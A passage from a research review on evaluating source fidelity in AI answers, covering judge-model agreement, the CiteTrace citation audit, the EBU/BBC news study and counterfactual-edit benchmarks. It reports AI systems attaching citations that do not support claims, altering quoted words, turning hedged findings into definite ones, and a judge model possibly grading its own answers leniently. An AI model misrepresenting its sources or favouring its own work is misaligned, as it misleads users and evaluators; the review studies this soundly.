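With Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge, Haiku itself handled 54% of the parts correctly and Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, handled 44%. The 95% interval for the difference ran from 1 to 19 percentage points. Mohammadi then had a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, judge the same answers. The scores fell to 30% for Haiku and 32% for Llama, so Haiku's lead disappeared. In the parts that Haiku had answered with the material in front of it, the rate of additions found rose from 25% with the first judge to 56% with the second. For Llama, it rose less, from 26% to 41%. Haiku may therefore have been too lenient with its own answers, but the two models also write differently, and the experiment can't separate these explanations. The original difference was only just statistically significant, so relying on it would have been risky anyway, but an evaluation with a single judge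 would have reported it as a finding.

Mohammadi also labelled some of the answers by hand without seeing the judge's verdicts. At first the grading scheme had no category for a correct answer with something added, and Mohammadi and the judge agreed on 28 of 30 parts. After Mohammadi added the category, they agreed on 18 of 30. Five of the twelve disagreements were Mohammadi's mistakes. With clearer rules, a new sample and a different set of answers, agreement was 20 of 30 for Haiku and 22 of 30 for Sonnet. People and models can tell whether a question has been answered, but they have trouble telling whether the answer is slightly stronger than the source, and many failures of preservation are of that kind.

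RAGAS had a different problem in the same pilot. It counted "I don't have that information" as an unsupported statement because nothing in the material states this. Mohammadi tried it on 20 answers, and it gave all of them less than full marks, including five that Mohammadi considered faultless. Someone using RAGAS to choose between two systems could penalise the one that indicates when a source lacks the information.

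Mohammadi cites a larger evaluation of 21 judge models, in which Norman and colleagues found that simple percentages of agreement overstate how good judges are because they include agreement by chance. They also found that the ranking of judges changes from one benchmark to another, so a judge's record on one task is weak evidence of its reliability on the next.

### CiteTrace

Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Verified Misguidance*, used a judge model to audit ten AI search systems from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Perplexity. Their dataset, CiteTrace, starts from 11,200 real questions, 400 from each of 28 communities on the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange. The subjects range from medicine and law to bicycle repair. They chose subjects where companies have an interest in what people believe, and left out those, such as mathematics, where questions have a single right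 answer.

Seo and colleagues put every question to every system within the same 15 days, using a prompt that asked for an accurate answer but said nothing about how to cite. The 112,000 responses contained about 1.27 million citations. They were able to download 58.3% of the cited pages, which accounted for 63.2% of the citations. Most of the other pages blocked automated visitors, came in formats such as PDF or returned nothing. After removing computer code, fragments and other unusable text, they had 761,495 pairs, each made up of a short piece of an answer, usually one or two sentences, and the page it cited.

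GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, read each pair and chose one of five labels:

| Score | Label | Meaning | Share of citations | Counted as a failure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Supported | The page contains the claim | 61.2% | no |
| 4 | Amplified | The answer is more certain, broader or more general than the page | 7.1% | no |
| 3 | Contradicted | The page argues the opposite | 1.1% | no |
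| 2 | Misattributed | The page has related content but doesn't make the claim in that context | 6.1% | yes |
| 1 | Fabricated | The claim isn't on the page | 24.5% | yes |

The headline failure rate of 30.6% combines the bottom two labels. Seo and colleagues chose this cut-off because a reader who opened the page in those cases couldn't verify the claim, whereas an amplified or contradicted claim appears on the page in some form. The cut-off is odd for judging fidelity because it doesn't treat as failures a citation to a page that argues the opposite or the sentence "The drug reduces relapse" with a citation to the drug report. If every label below "Supported" counted as a failure, the rate would be 38.8%.

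Even the stricter count would miss many omissions. The judge's instructions asked it to look at the main claim, and they accepted a summary that leaves out details as long as it keeps the source's meaning, scope and certainty. A judge might pass the trimmed answer under those instructions or might not. (The section on tests of whether conditions, scope and certainty survive covers methods designed to catch such cases.)

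The citation failure rate ranged from 12.3% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 44.9% for GPT-5 mini. Larger models from the same companies had similar rates, 13.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 42.3% for GPT-5. Differences between companies accounted for 88% of the variation in fidelity between systems. Perplexity was an exception, since its reasoning model failed on 18.0% of citations and its standard model on 34.1%.

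Part of the difference between companies may come from how Seo and colleagues extracted the text. Anthropic and Google return the cited text as a marked block. For the other three companies, Seo and colleagues took the last two sentences before each citation marker. If a citation was meant only for the second sentence, the judge also saw a sentence that the page was never supposed to support, which could make a sound citation look bad. This can't explain the gap between Perplexity's two models, since the extraction was the same for both, but it is a reason to be careful when comparing OpenAI with Anthropic.

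How much do the judge's own errors matter? Seo and colleagues compared its labels with the majority view of three people on 200 examples, and they agreed on 90.5%. The sample deliberately contained many examples of the rarer labels, so agreement on the full dataset could be higher or lower. Collecting more citations doesn't reduce this kind of error. Suppose the judge fails a share $c$ of the bad citations and, by mistake, a share $f$ of the good ones. If the true failure rate is $p$, the measured rate $q$ will be

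$$q = cp + f(1-p), \qquad\text{so}\qquad p = \frac{q-f}{c-f}.$$

If the judge catches 90% of bad citations and wrongly fails 5% of good ones, the true overall failure rate is 30.1%, almost the same as the measured one. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the true rate would be 8.6% instead of 12.3%. If the judge wrongly fails 10% of good citations instead, the overall rate falls to 25.8% and Haiku's to 2.9%. These error rates are invented, but they show that the finding that failures were common is fairly safe, while the rate for the best systems could be off by a factor of four. The ranking of the systems would stay the same as long as the judge made the same kinds of mistakes on all of them.

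The missing pages are another source of uncertainty. Downloads failed for 67.9% of forum pages but only 19.6% of news pages. Seo and colleagues argue that their failure rates are therefore lower bounds. This makes sense for their measure of whether a page is a suitable kind of source for its subject, because forums often score badly on it. It is less convincing for fidelity, as there is no obvious reason why models would misreport forum posts more often than news articles. Some errors could also make the failure rates too high. Seo and colleagues capped the text from each page at 50,000 characters, so a claim supported near the end of a long page could look fabricated. A page may also have changed since the system read it.

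The label "Fabricated" is misleading because it means only that the judge didn't find the claim on the cited page. The claim may be true, and the model may have taken it from another page or from memory. Since most citations are either supported or fabricated, Seo and colleagues suggest that models make a nearly all-or-nothing choice between using a source and ignoring it. The data would also fit a system that uses its sources but often attaches the wrong link. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't identify which stage of a system caused a failure.

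An answer is also much more likely to contain a bad citation than any single citation is to be bad. Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed on 13.1% of its citations, but it averaged 12.7 citations per answer, and 62.9% of its answers contained at least one failure. If failures were independent and every answer had the average number of citations, about 83% of answers would contain one. Failures therefore probably cluster in some answers, though differences in the number of citations per answer may explain part of the gap.

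The systems with the most faithful citations were not the best at choosing sources either. Seo and colleagues rated 30.1% of Claude Haiku's citations as pointing to an unsuitable kind of source, such as a personal blog cited for a medical question, compared with 8.0% for GPT-5.

### The EBU and BBC study

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, and the BBC used journalists instead of a judge model to rate answers. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 news questions, in 14 languages, to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity between 24 May and 10 June 2025. The questions came from what audiences search for, such as "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?", and the broadcasters didn't choose them to make the assistants fail. In total, 271 journalists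 rated about 3,000 answers, and the main results come from the 2,709 answers to the shared questions.

The journalists rated each answer for accuracy, sourcing, the separation of opinion from fact, editorialising and context. They could report no issues, some issues or significant issues. A significant accuracy issue was an error that could materially mislead a reader. They found at least one significant issue in 45% of answers and at least one issue of any severity in 81%, so the result depends a lot on the threshold, as it does with CiteTrace.

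Sourcing was the most common problem, with significant issues in 31% of answers. The similarity to CiteTrace's 30.6% is a coincidence, because the EBU figure is a share of answers and CiteTrace's is a share of citations. The EBU also counted answers that gave no source, which CiteTrace couldn't grade. Gemini had significant sourcing issues in 72% of its answers, compared with 24% for ChatGPT and 15% each for Copilot and Perplexity. Without Gemini, the overall rate would have been about 18%.

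The wording of the questions may have contributed to Gemini's result. The broadcasters asked the assistants to use their own material where possible, with instructions such as "Use NPR sources where possible". Gemini often used phrases like "according to" the broadcaster but linked to a different source or gave no link. The EBU suggests that Gemini was following the instruction only in its wording. If so, users who don't name a preferred source might see less of this behaviour.

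The journalists' comments show several ways a citation can fail. One Gemini answer described American tariffs on Canada and Mexico as applying to "fentanyl-related items", but the White House page it cited presented them as a punishment for not acting against fentanyl trafficking. Perplexity found nothing on a Georgian broadcaster's site about whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, yet its answer was that, according to the broadcaster, he had not. Finland's Yle described "ceremonial citations", links that make an answer look well researched but don't support it.

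Quotations are easier to check than paraphrases, because the words either appear in the source or they don't. Of the 1,053 answers with direct quotations, 12% had significant problems with them. In an answer about a strike in Birmingham, Perplexity turned a union leader's "savage pay cuts" into "drastic pay reductions" and kept the quotation marks. The quotation is false, though a judge looking for the same meaning might well pass it.

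Journalists judged accuracy separately from fidelity, using the facts as they stood on the day of the answer, and found significant accuracy problems in 20% of answers. Some of these answers followed their sources. For example, Copilot told the BBC that a bird flu vaccine trial "is underway in Oxford" and cited a BBC article from 2006. A claim-by-claim check against the article might find nothing wrong, because the problem is that the answer left out the article's date.

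The rating for context came closest to catching omissions. Journalists judged whether each answer gave a non-expert enough information to understand the issue, and they found significant problems in 14% of answers. But they were comparing the answer with what a reader needs rather than with its source. An answer could fail because its source had too little information, or pass despite omitting a condition in the source that the journalist didn't think important.

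The graders worked for organisations that compete with AI assistants for audiences, although they didn't know which assistant had written which answer. Each broadcaster's project team checked every significant issue its journalists had reported. This removes false alarms but doesn't find errors the journalists missed, so if anything it probably lowered the figures.

The BBC had run a similar study a few months earlier, on answers from December 2024. In the BBC's own results, the share of answers with significant issues fell from 51% of 362 to 37% of 237. The drop is too large to be plausibly due to chance. But the broadcasters had to choose their questions further in advance for the second study, so they probably asked about fewer fast-moving stories, which assistants handle badly. On the other hand, the first study used paid versions of some assistants, while the second used only free ones.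 The assistants probably improved, though it is hard to say by how much.

In a press release about the study, the EBU (2025) said it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026), a July report on an EBU event, repeated the 2025 figures of 45% and 31%. In Poland, the readership research body Polskie Badania Czytelnictwa presented its own replication in January 2026. Markowska (2026) reports in *Jak sztuczna inteligencja przeinacza wiadomości. Analiza PBC* that the results were close to those from other countries.

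### From failure rates to fidelity

An answer that distorts its source is unfaithful on that point, however the model produced it. Audits that compare answers with their sources are therefore good evidence that unfaithful answers were common in the systems they covered. Seo and colleagues and the EBU used different graders, questions and definitions, and no plausible amount of grading error would bring the rate of unfaithful answers in either audit close to zero. The exact rates are less certain, and they apply only to the versions tested. Seo and colleagues warn that their rankings could reverse within a few months.

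Passes are harder to interpret. CiteTrace found that 61.2% of citations were supported, but it didn't test whether the cited pages influenced the answers, so this figure isn't a fidelity rate. On a question about vitamin A in fish oil, all ten systems reached the same conclusion. Anthropic's models cited the US National Institutes of Health, and all their citations passed. Perplexity's and Google's models cited marketing blogs, and 80% to 100% of their citations failed. Since those models reached the conclusion with citations that mostly didn't support what they wrote, Anthropic's models might also have reached it without the page they cited.

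The EBU results raise a similar doubt. Excluding sourcing problems, the questions with the fewest significant issues included how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup (9%) and where Elon Musk is from (14%). Those with the most included whether Trump was starting a trade war (48%) and how many people had died in the Myanmar earthquake (47%). Assistants did best on stable, well-known facts, which a model can often supply from memory.

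An audit can still set an upper limit on the fidelity rate. If the judge's labels are right, at most 61.2% of the citations in CiteTrace belong to statements that faithfully reflect the cited page. The true rate will be lower, because the judge will have accepted some statements that omit a condition stated on the page and others that the system drew from memory or another page. Measuring how much lower requires changing the sources and running the systems again.

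## Experiments that change or remove the source

A tester can find out whether answers depend on their sources by changing a source and asking the same question again. The basic experiment takes four runs per question and needs no access to the model's internals.

### Four runs

Suppose the question is how long the drug trial lasted. The tester asks it first with the original report and then without the report (the no-source run). For the third run, the tester changes "12-week" to "17-week" everywhere in the report. For the fourth, the tester deletes only the trial's length from the original report.

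| Run | A faithful system answers | A system using memory answers | What the faithful answer rules out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original report | 12 weeks | 12 weeks | a misreading |
| No report | 12 weeks, or "I don't know" | 12 weeks | memory, but only if the model doesn't know |
| Report with 17 weeks | 17 weeks | 12 weeks | memory, and almost any guess |
| Report without the length | "The report doesn't give it" | 12 weeks | filling gaps from memory |

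Answering "12 weeks" in the no-source run should not count against a system. But if the model can't produce the figure in several tries, the match in the original run probably didn't come from memory. For the no-source run, the tester should remove any instruction to answer only from the report, because a model that follows that instruction would decline even if it could answer from memory.

The run with 17 weeks is the direct test of dependence. The run without the length catches a habit that the others can miss, since a model may copy any figure it finds and still fill a gap from memory without telling the reader. (Testers can also edit a qualifier such as "under 65", or the passage behind a citation, as later sections describe.)

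*FIDES* runs each question with and without its passage and keeps the ones on which models have strong memories, so that the edited passage conflicts with what the models remember. A model with no memory of a fact can easily follow a passage that changes it. Because of this filter, the results apply to well-known facts and probably overstate how often memory interferes elsewhere.

In 2021, Longpre and colleagues replaced facts in passages with similar but incorrect ones and found that models had a strong tendency to answer from their training instead of the passage. Wu, Wu and Zou (2024), in *ClashEval*, asked six models 1,294 questions with and without a document, and edited the documents by varying amounts. When the document was wrong and the model's answer without it was right, the share of answers that followed the document ranged from 31% for Claude Opus to 63% for GPT-3.5.

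### The same question with and without the answer

Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs*, built a benchmark called PFaithBench around the first and last rows of the table. It appeared in October 2026 and has 3,344 questions. Each comes with a sufficient context, which contains the answer, and an insufficient one, which is nearly the same text without it. For example, one passage says compulsory schooling began in "Massachusetts in 1852", and its partner omits the place and year. For questions that require several facts, the researchers replaced one of the necessary passages with an irrelevant one. For the rest, a language model rewrote the text, and two postgraduate students checked that the answer could no longer be worked out. This check eliminated more than a fifth of the rewrites.

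The instructions told the models to answer only from the context and otherwise to write "I don't know". A judge model then sorted every answer into correct ($C$), wrong ($W$) or declined ($\text{IDK}$). Writing $y^+$ for the answer with sufficient context and $y^-$ for the answer with insufficient context, the main measures are

$$\text{over-answering} = P(y^- \in \{C, W\}), \qquad \text{over-abstention} = P(y^+ = \text{IDK}),$$

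$$\text{leakage} = P(y^- = C), \qquad \text{strict accuracy} = P(y^+ = C \text{ and } y^- = \text{IDK}).$$

The results cover 27 openly available models, all released no later than April 2026. Twelve of them appear twice, once with a step-by-step "thinking" mode and once without, which makes 39 entries.

Nearly all the models answered too often rather than too seldom. Average over-answering ranged from 12% for Olmo-3-7B, which also declined nearly half the questions it could have answered, to 85% for Qwen3-1.7B in thinking mode. Thinking often increased over-answering. It raised Qwen3.6-27B's rate from 28% to 57%, although it lowered Qwen3.5-9B's from 32% to 17% and gave that model the highest strict accuracy, 64%. Zhang, Peng and colleagues suggest that training is partly responsible, because common methods reward correct answers and treat "I don't know" as a mistake.

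Strict accuracy can be much lower than the two scores that go into it. On 791 questions with accurate documents, Gemma-4-31B, an open model from Google, answered 85.5% correctly when the document contained the fact and declined 84.3% when it didn't. Its strict accuracy was only 70.7%, because the two kinds of failure fell on almost entirely different questions, with fewer than 1% failing both ways. We would expect roughly this pattern if the model fails to decline mainly on questions it already knows the answer to, since it seldom gets those wrong when the document contains the fact.

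The two contexts also have to match closely. Zhang, Peng and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B to answer one type of question, always with sufficient context, and to decline another type, always with insufficient context. The model learned to use the question type to decide whether to answer. Afterwards it answered 63% of the first type when the evidence was missing and declined 62% of the second when the evidence was there. When they trained it on matched pairs instead, strict accuracy on the two types rose from 30% and 40% to 61% and 75%. A model could use the same shortcut to do well on an evaluation with unmatched questions.

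### How much leaks from memory?

Leakage is the share of questions that a model answers correctly even though the context no longer supports the answer. It ranged from 5.8% for the Olmo family to 14.7% for the Llama family. Dividing these figures by the over-answering rates shows that leakage made up between 15% and 41% of the answers that models should have withheld, and the rest were wrong under the scoring rules.

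Those rules miss some leakage, though. A quarter of the benchmark uses counterfactual documents, taken from a dataset that had replaced a true fact in each with a false one. One such document states that the singer Camila Cabello's native language is Catalan. When the researchers removed that sentence, Llama-3.3-70B answered "Spanish", which is true. Zhang, Peng and colleagues present this as a typical case of leakage, but their formula doesn't count it, because it only counts answers that match the reference answer, which here is "Catalan".

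The effect on the scores is large. One version of Llama-3.1-8B, trained to answer practically everything, had a leakage rate of 30% on the accurate documents and 2% on the counterfactual ones. If the counterfactual questions, a quarter of the total, also add almost no leakage for the other models, leakage on the remaining questions ranges from about 8% to 20%.

Leakage is also an imperfect measure of memory. In the Cabello case, Llama reasoned that she was born in Havana and that Cubans speak Spanish. The document gave her birthplace, so Llama combined a clue from the source with general knowledge and may not have remembered anything about her languages. Leakage also misses answers that a model knows but withholds because it was instructed to decline. The measure therefore can't replace a no-source run in which the model may answer freely.

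A pass on strict accuracy rules out a system that ignores its documents, since that system would answer whether or not the document contained the fact. But a system that checks whether the document covers the question and, if it does, answers from memory would pass every time on accurate documents. To catch it, the tester has to change the fact as well as remove it.

### Why scores halve on counterfactual documents

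PFaithBench includes this harder test, and most models do badly on it. Gemma-4-31B's strict accuracy fell from 70.7% on the accurate documents to 34.8% on their counterfactual versions. It would be natural to conclude that the model put its memory above the source in about half of these cases. But strict accuracy can fall for several reasons, and two models with almost the same scores show how different these can be. (The figures for Qwen3-8B are without thinking mode, and all figures are percentages.)

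| | Gemma-4-31B, accurate | Gemma-4-31B, counterfactual | Qwen3-8B, accurate | Qwen3-8B, counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer in the document: correct | 85.5 | 42.1 | 82.7 | 39.2 |
| Answer in the document: declined | 8.9 | 13.3 | 13.9 | 45.8 |
| Answer in the document: another answer | 5.7 | 44.6 | 3.4 | 15.1 |
| Answer removed: declined | 84.3 | 82.4 | 85.2 | 85.1 |
| Strict accuracy | 70.7 | 34.8 | 69.2 | 34.6 |

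Neither model became noticeably worse at declining when the answer was missing. The whole change came from runs where the document contained an answer. In those runs, Gemma mostly gave a different answer, while Qwen mostly declined to answer. A model that declines to say that Cabello's native language is Catalan has failed to report its source, but it hasn't replaced the source's answer with one from memory.

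Gemma's case looks more like answering from memory, and the scoring is consistent with that. The judge is instructed to treat the reference answer as correct even when it is counterfactual, so it marks "Spanish" wrong. It also marks any other mismatch wrong, and the results don't separate the remembered fact from other errors.

PFaithBench took these edited documents from ConFiQA, a dataset that Bi, Huang and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Context-DPO* and built from facts about subjects with frequently visited Wikipedia pages. They counted answers that matched the edited document separately from answers that matched the original fact. On the simplest questions, GPT-4o gave the document's answer 12% of the time and the original fact 57% of the time. Llama-2-7B, an older and much smaller model, gave the document's answer 62% of the time and the original fact 26% of the time. Answering from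 remembered facts was therefore a common error on these documents in 2024, and it probably explains a good part of Gemma's score.

Two features of the PFaithBench results suggest that remembered facts don't explain the whole drop in accuracy. None of the 39 entries gave the counterfactual answer more than 54% of the time. And Qwen3-0.6B, which has about a fiftieth of Gemma's parameters and presumably remembers far fewer facts, fell from 80% correct to 44% while declining to answer only slightly more often. If memory were the only cause, such a small model should have lost less accuracy. Some of the edited documents may be confusing, or some reference answers may be poor.

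### Replacing every name and number

In *MemoReason* (September 2026), Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues changed many facts in each source rather than editing just one. They wrote twelve questions for each of 100 introductions to Wikipedia articles on famous subjects, such as the Apollo programme and Toyota, giving 1,200 tasks. They then made ten fictitious versions of each introduction by replacing all its people, places, organisations, dates and quantities.

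The researchers kept the documents coherent. An invented number of casualties still had to equal the invented dead plus the invented injured, events had to stay in order, and lifespans had to be realistic. The new names had to be pronounceable, and the researchers searched the web and Wikipedia to make sure they didn't already exist. An AI agent drafted the annotations, but people changed almost half of the questions and answers. The whole job took about 200 hours.

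Some questions have answers that change with the names and numbers, some have answers that stay the same, and the rest ask for information the document doesn't contain. All nine models were instructed to use only the document.

On reasoning questions whose answers changed, every model did significantly worse with the fictitious documents, evidently because familiar subjects make documents easier to reason about. The average drops were between 6.5 and 8.1 percentage points. The largest drop for any one kind of question was 15.7 points, for OLMo-3-7B-Instruct on questions that required inference rather than calculation. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the strongest model in both settings, but its accuracy across all the tasks still fell from 95.7% to 92.3%, raising its error rate by nearly 80%.

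Tighidet and colleagues checked whether the wrong answers came from memory replacing the source. If a model had skipped the document and recalled the real fact, its mistakes on the fictitious versions should often match the answer to the original question. They rarely did, with a "shortcut rate" between 1.0% and 3.2% on reasoning questions. In one typical mistake that doesn't match, a fictitious document gives 1938 for the liberation of "Velanthor" and 1949 for the founding of its government, and OLMo-3-7B-Instruct calculated the gap as 9 years instead of 11. It seems to have got the sum or the dates wrong.

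However, replacing every name almost guaranteed a low rate. Velanthor is an invented name, so the question gave the models no cue to recall the real country. A second test is more informative because the researchers kept the famous names and changed only the numbers and dates, so a model reading about Apollo could have recalled the real figures instead. The shortcut rate in the four models they tested was still only 2.0% to 3.2%.

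This rate is an average over all the questions, with a question that had no mistakes counted as zero, so it understates the share of mistakes that were the remembered fact. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a rate of 2.8% and made 307 mistakes. With 300 questions and ten versions of each, anywhere from about 3% to 28% of those mistakes could have been the remembered fact. As a share of all answers, the rate is an upper limit. None of the four models can have given the old answer in place of the new one in more than 3.2% of cases, so memory seldom overrode these documents when the instructions were clear and the edits were sensible.

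A tester who treated the drop in accuracy as the share of answers that came from memory would misdescribe most of the errors. A system's performance on famous subjects also overstates how well it will handle a tenant's lease or an unpublished trial. Tighidet and colleagues do not establish the mechanism. They tested whether documents with more common names produced larger drops in one model and found no clear relationship.

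### Two copies and a wrong document

When an experiment compares an original document with an edited one, the answer may change because the edited version usually looks stranger, rather than because of the new value. *Encode Once, Answer Many* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using two edited copies that differ in one fact, each with its own invented value, such as a made-up name or date. Both copies are equally strange, so a difference between the answers is much easier to attribute to the value.

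Their paper is mainly about storing documents in a model's weights, but they also ran the test on an ordinary model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, with the document in its context. The model gave the value from the copy it was reading 93.8% of the time, and it got both copies of a pair right 88.6% of the time. Without the document, it gave the right invented value 0.4% of the time. A match was therefore about 235 times as likely with the document as without it. The ratio for the famous drug trial was 1.19, which looks very weak by comparison.

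They also asked questions with the wrong document, a passage chosen at random from a different example. The passage could not supply the answer, and the instructions didn't tell the model to decline, so the right comparison is its score with no document. The model answered 17.1% of questions correctly with the wrong document and 18.4% with none. The correct answers it gave with the wrong document didn't come from that document, but a tester who saw only the document and a correct answer might have assumed the answer did.

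This control also tests whether having any document helps, perhaps by making the model more careful or prompting it to answer in a certain style. The unrelated passage didn't help here, and in 6.3% of cases the model used something from it in its answer. A test that only checks whether answers follow edits would miss this unwanted dependence on a source.

A further test used passages that contradict a fact the model always got right on its own, such as the location of a famous landmark. The model followed the passage 84.7% of the time and gave the real fact 11.9% of the time. On PFaithBench's counterfactual documents, a Qwen3 model of the same size gave the document's answer in only 37% of cases. The two tests used different instructions and documents, so the gap is hard to explain exactly, but it strengthens the suspicion that the documents themselves, as well as the models' memories, contributed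 to the halved scores on PFaithBench.

Models followed their memory over the source in at most 3% of answers in MemoReason, 12% here, and 57% for GPT-4o on ConFiQA. Any single figure for how often models ignore their sources would be misleading without the documents and instructions that produced it. These experiments also did not include the strongest models of late 2026, which may behave differently.

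### What else an edit changes

An edit can make a document so implausible that a model ignores it. One question in *ClashEval* asks for the maximum daily dose of the drug olanzapine for agitation. The document gives 30 mg, but GPT-4o answered 20 mg without it. GPT-4o answered 45 mg when Wu and colleagues changed the document's figure to 45 mg, but went back to 20 mg when they changed it to 300 mg. It also accepted Sevastopol as a man's birthplace in place of Simferopol, but not "Simpsonsopolis". Across their questions, models followed the document less often the further the edit strayed from the model's own answer.

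A tester who used only 300 mg would conclude that GPT-4o ignores its source on doses, while one who used only 45 mg would conclude that it doesn't. An invented value therefore has to be believable as well as unlikely to come from memory, such as seventeen weeks rather than seventeen years for a drug trial.

Rejecting an edit may also be sensible. A doctor would not want an assistant to pass on a dose of 300 mg without comment. But GPT-4o's silent return to 20 mg was not a good response either, because the unedited document also gave a different figure. The best answer would give the document's figure and warn that it looks wrong, which would still be faithful to the document.

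Automatic scoring often penalises answers that give the document's claim but warn that it is wrong. Bi and colleagues count an answer as following the document only if it neither negates the edited fact nor mentions the original one, so "The passage gives Catalan, but her native language is Spanish" would fail. This rule makes sense for catching models that mention the document's claim only to reject it, but it also makes careful models look unfaithful, which may partly explain why GPT-4o scored so low. It is better to count five outcomes separately: the document's value, the document's value with a warning, the remembered value, a refusal and anything else.

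How often a model follows a document depends on the prompt. Qwen2-7B followed ConFiQA's documents 24% of the time, but 58% when the prompts presented the document as an opinion and added explicit instructions. Someone testing a product should therefore use the product's own instructions, even if others would give a better score.

Edits can also make a document contradict itself. Bi and colleagues replaced every form of a name but left the accurate description around it, so an edited document described Cabello as a Havana-born native speaker of Catalan. Tighidet and colleagues measured the effect of such mixtures by replacing only some of the names and numbers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 95.7% on the real documents, 91.9% with 80% of the items replaced and 92.3% with all of them replaced. Five of the other six models they tested also scored slightly higher with all the items replaced than with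 80% replaced. These differences are too small to prove much, but they fit the idea that partly changed documents are the hardest to follow.

A changed document may also be harder to read, whatever the model remembers. Questions in MemoReason whose answers stay the same can test for this. Their documents contain just as many unfamiliar names, so if unfamiliar text were the whole problem, accuracy on these questions should fall as well. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, it fell by 1.7 points, which could be chance, compared with 7.8 points on the reasoning questions whose answers changed. For OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, it fell by 6.0 points compared with 7.8, so most of that model's drop may have little to do with the change in the answer. Changing only the names lowered OLMo's accuracy on unchanged answers by 3.8 points, while changing only the numbers and dates made no clear difference. For Qwen3.5-35B, the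 numbers and dates mattered instead. A tester can therefore add a few questions that the edit shouldn't affect and see whether the model still gets them right.

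## Tests of whether conditions, scope and certainty survive

Editing the drug report can show that an answer took the trial's length from it, but not that the answer kept the other conditions. Checking whether the report supports the answer doesn't show this either, because answers that say less pass more easily. The trimmed answer, "The drug reduced relapse in a trial", would pass, and so would "A trial took place". Tests of preservation therefore start from the report's conditions and check whether the answer keeps them.

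### Checking in both directions

A two-way check looks for what the answer adds to the source as well as for what it leaves out. If $S$ is the set of conditions in the source and $A$ the set in the answer, then

$$\text{omission} = 1 - \frac{|A \cap S|}{|S|}, \qquad \text{invention} = \frac{|A \setminus S|}{|A|}.$$

Suppose the drug report has three conditions: one trial, 12 weeks, and adults under 65. The trimmed answer keeps at most the first, so its omission rate is at least two thirds and its invention rate is zero. An answer that kept all three and added "with mild symptoms" would have an omission rate of zero and an invention rate of one quarter.

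In *LLMs Do Not See Age*, Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI summaries of research preserve age groups. They gave three models the abstracts of the studies behind each of 44 systematic reviews (papers that combine the existing studies on a question) and asked for a summary. They then checked each summary for the age terms in the review's own published abstract. For reviews about adults, GPT-4.1 Nano, a small OpenAI model, omitted 19% of these terms, and Longformer, an older model for long documents, omitted about half.

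For reviews about children, Qwen2.5-14B omitted only about 2% of the terms, the best result of the three, but 58% of the age terms it used matched nothing in the published abstract. Measuring omission alone would have put it first. (Its exact figures deserve little trust, since with another prompt its invention rate exceeded 100%, which no share can do.)

The published abstract is also a questionable standard. One summary of research on helping young adults stop smoking mentioned prisoners, and the check counted this as an invention because the review's abstract didn't mention them, though one of the underlying studies might have. A test of fidelity should compare the answer with the text the model received.

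### Which omissions count?

An obvious objection to counting omissions is that every short answer omits something. A real trial report also gives the hospital, the statistical method and the number of people who dropped out, and an answer that kept all of it would reproduce the report. A tester who looks for omissions will always find some, so finding them doesn't prove that the answer misrepresents its source.

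The objection is right about omissions in general, but a tester can avoid the problem by listing the conditions that matter before anyone sees an answer. For a doctor's question about relapse, the list might include the age limit, the length of the trial and the fact that there was only one trial, but not the hospital's name. A tester who writes the list after seeing the answers can add conditions to make a system fail, or leave out the ones it missed so that it passes.

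Keeping an answer short often doesn't justify leaving out conditions. The full answer about the drug has twelve words and the trimmed one has seven. If it is unclear whether the listed conditions would fit, the tester can ask a person to write an answer of the same length as the AI's and count how many conditions it includes.

The ready-made list in *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition* (2026) includes six questions about certainty, such as whether a summary leaves out hedges like "may" or presents a speculative idea as established fact. These questions suit any source, so they can't identify the conditions that matter in a particular one, such as an age limit.

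Du, Lu and Qu (2026), in *Possible or Definite?*, set specific conditions in advance. From 1,200 hospital documents they extracted 9,184 pairs, each containing a finding and the words that show how sure the doctor was, such as "pneumonia" and "possible". They used fixed rules rather than a language model to extract the pairs, so that no model would help create the test used to evaluate it. Three models then summarised each document for another clinician or rewrote it for the patient.

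The models kept 33% to 55% of the findings. Among those they kept, they preserved the level of certainty in only 34% to 46%, and they turned 38% to 45% into definite statements. Telling the models to preserve uncertainty helped, but the best result was still 63%. BERTScore, a common measure of how similar two texts are in meaning, stayed at around 82% throughout, so it barely reflected the difference.

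Brevity could justify dropping findings, since a good handover summary leaves out a lot and Du and colleagues didn't ask which findings the next doctor needed. But it doesn't justify the models making a finding more certain, because "possible pneumonia" is only one word longer than "pneumonia". Two of the researchers also checked 891 of the pairs on the list and judged only 82% correct.

When Du and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Flash directly how certain a phrase was, it chose the correct level out of five 78% of the time, so an inability to recognise hedges probably doesn't explain the models' failures.

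### Which changes are legitimate?

A test also needs rules for answers that change the source's wording. Sarkar, Poelitz and Kewenig (2026), in *From Binary Groundedness to Support Relations*, object to labelling answers simply "supported" or "unsupported". They gave four commercial systems a report listing the total revenue of an invented company, Acme, as $847.2 million, and asked for Acme's revenue. One system gave the bare figure, another wrote "over $847 million", and another called it "revenue", on the unstated assumption that the user meant total revenue. The report supports all of these answers, but in different ways.

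They propose a taxonomy of such relations, which they have yet to build and validate. Applied to the drug report, its candidate categories might look like this:

| Relation to the report | Possible answer | Effect on the conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Direct quotation | "in adults under 65, in one 12-week trial" | keeps them |
| Paraphrase | "In a single trial lasting 12 weeks, the drug made relapse less common among adults under 65" | keeps them |
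| Deduction | "The drug reduced relapse in a trial that lasted less than six months" | loses the age limit and the exact length |
| Deduction with an added assumption | "The drug reduced relapse in adults below retirement age" | keeps the age limit only where people retire at 65 |
| Induction | "The drug reduces relapse in adults under 65" | extends one trial's result to everyone in the age group |

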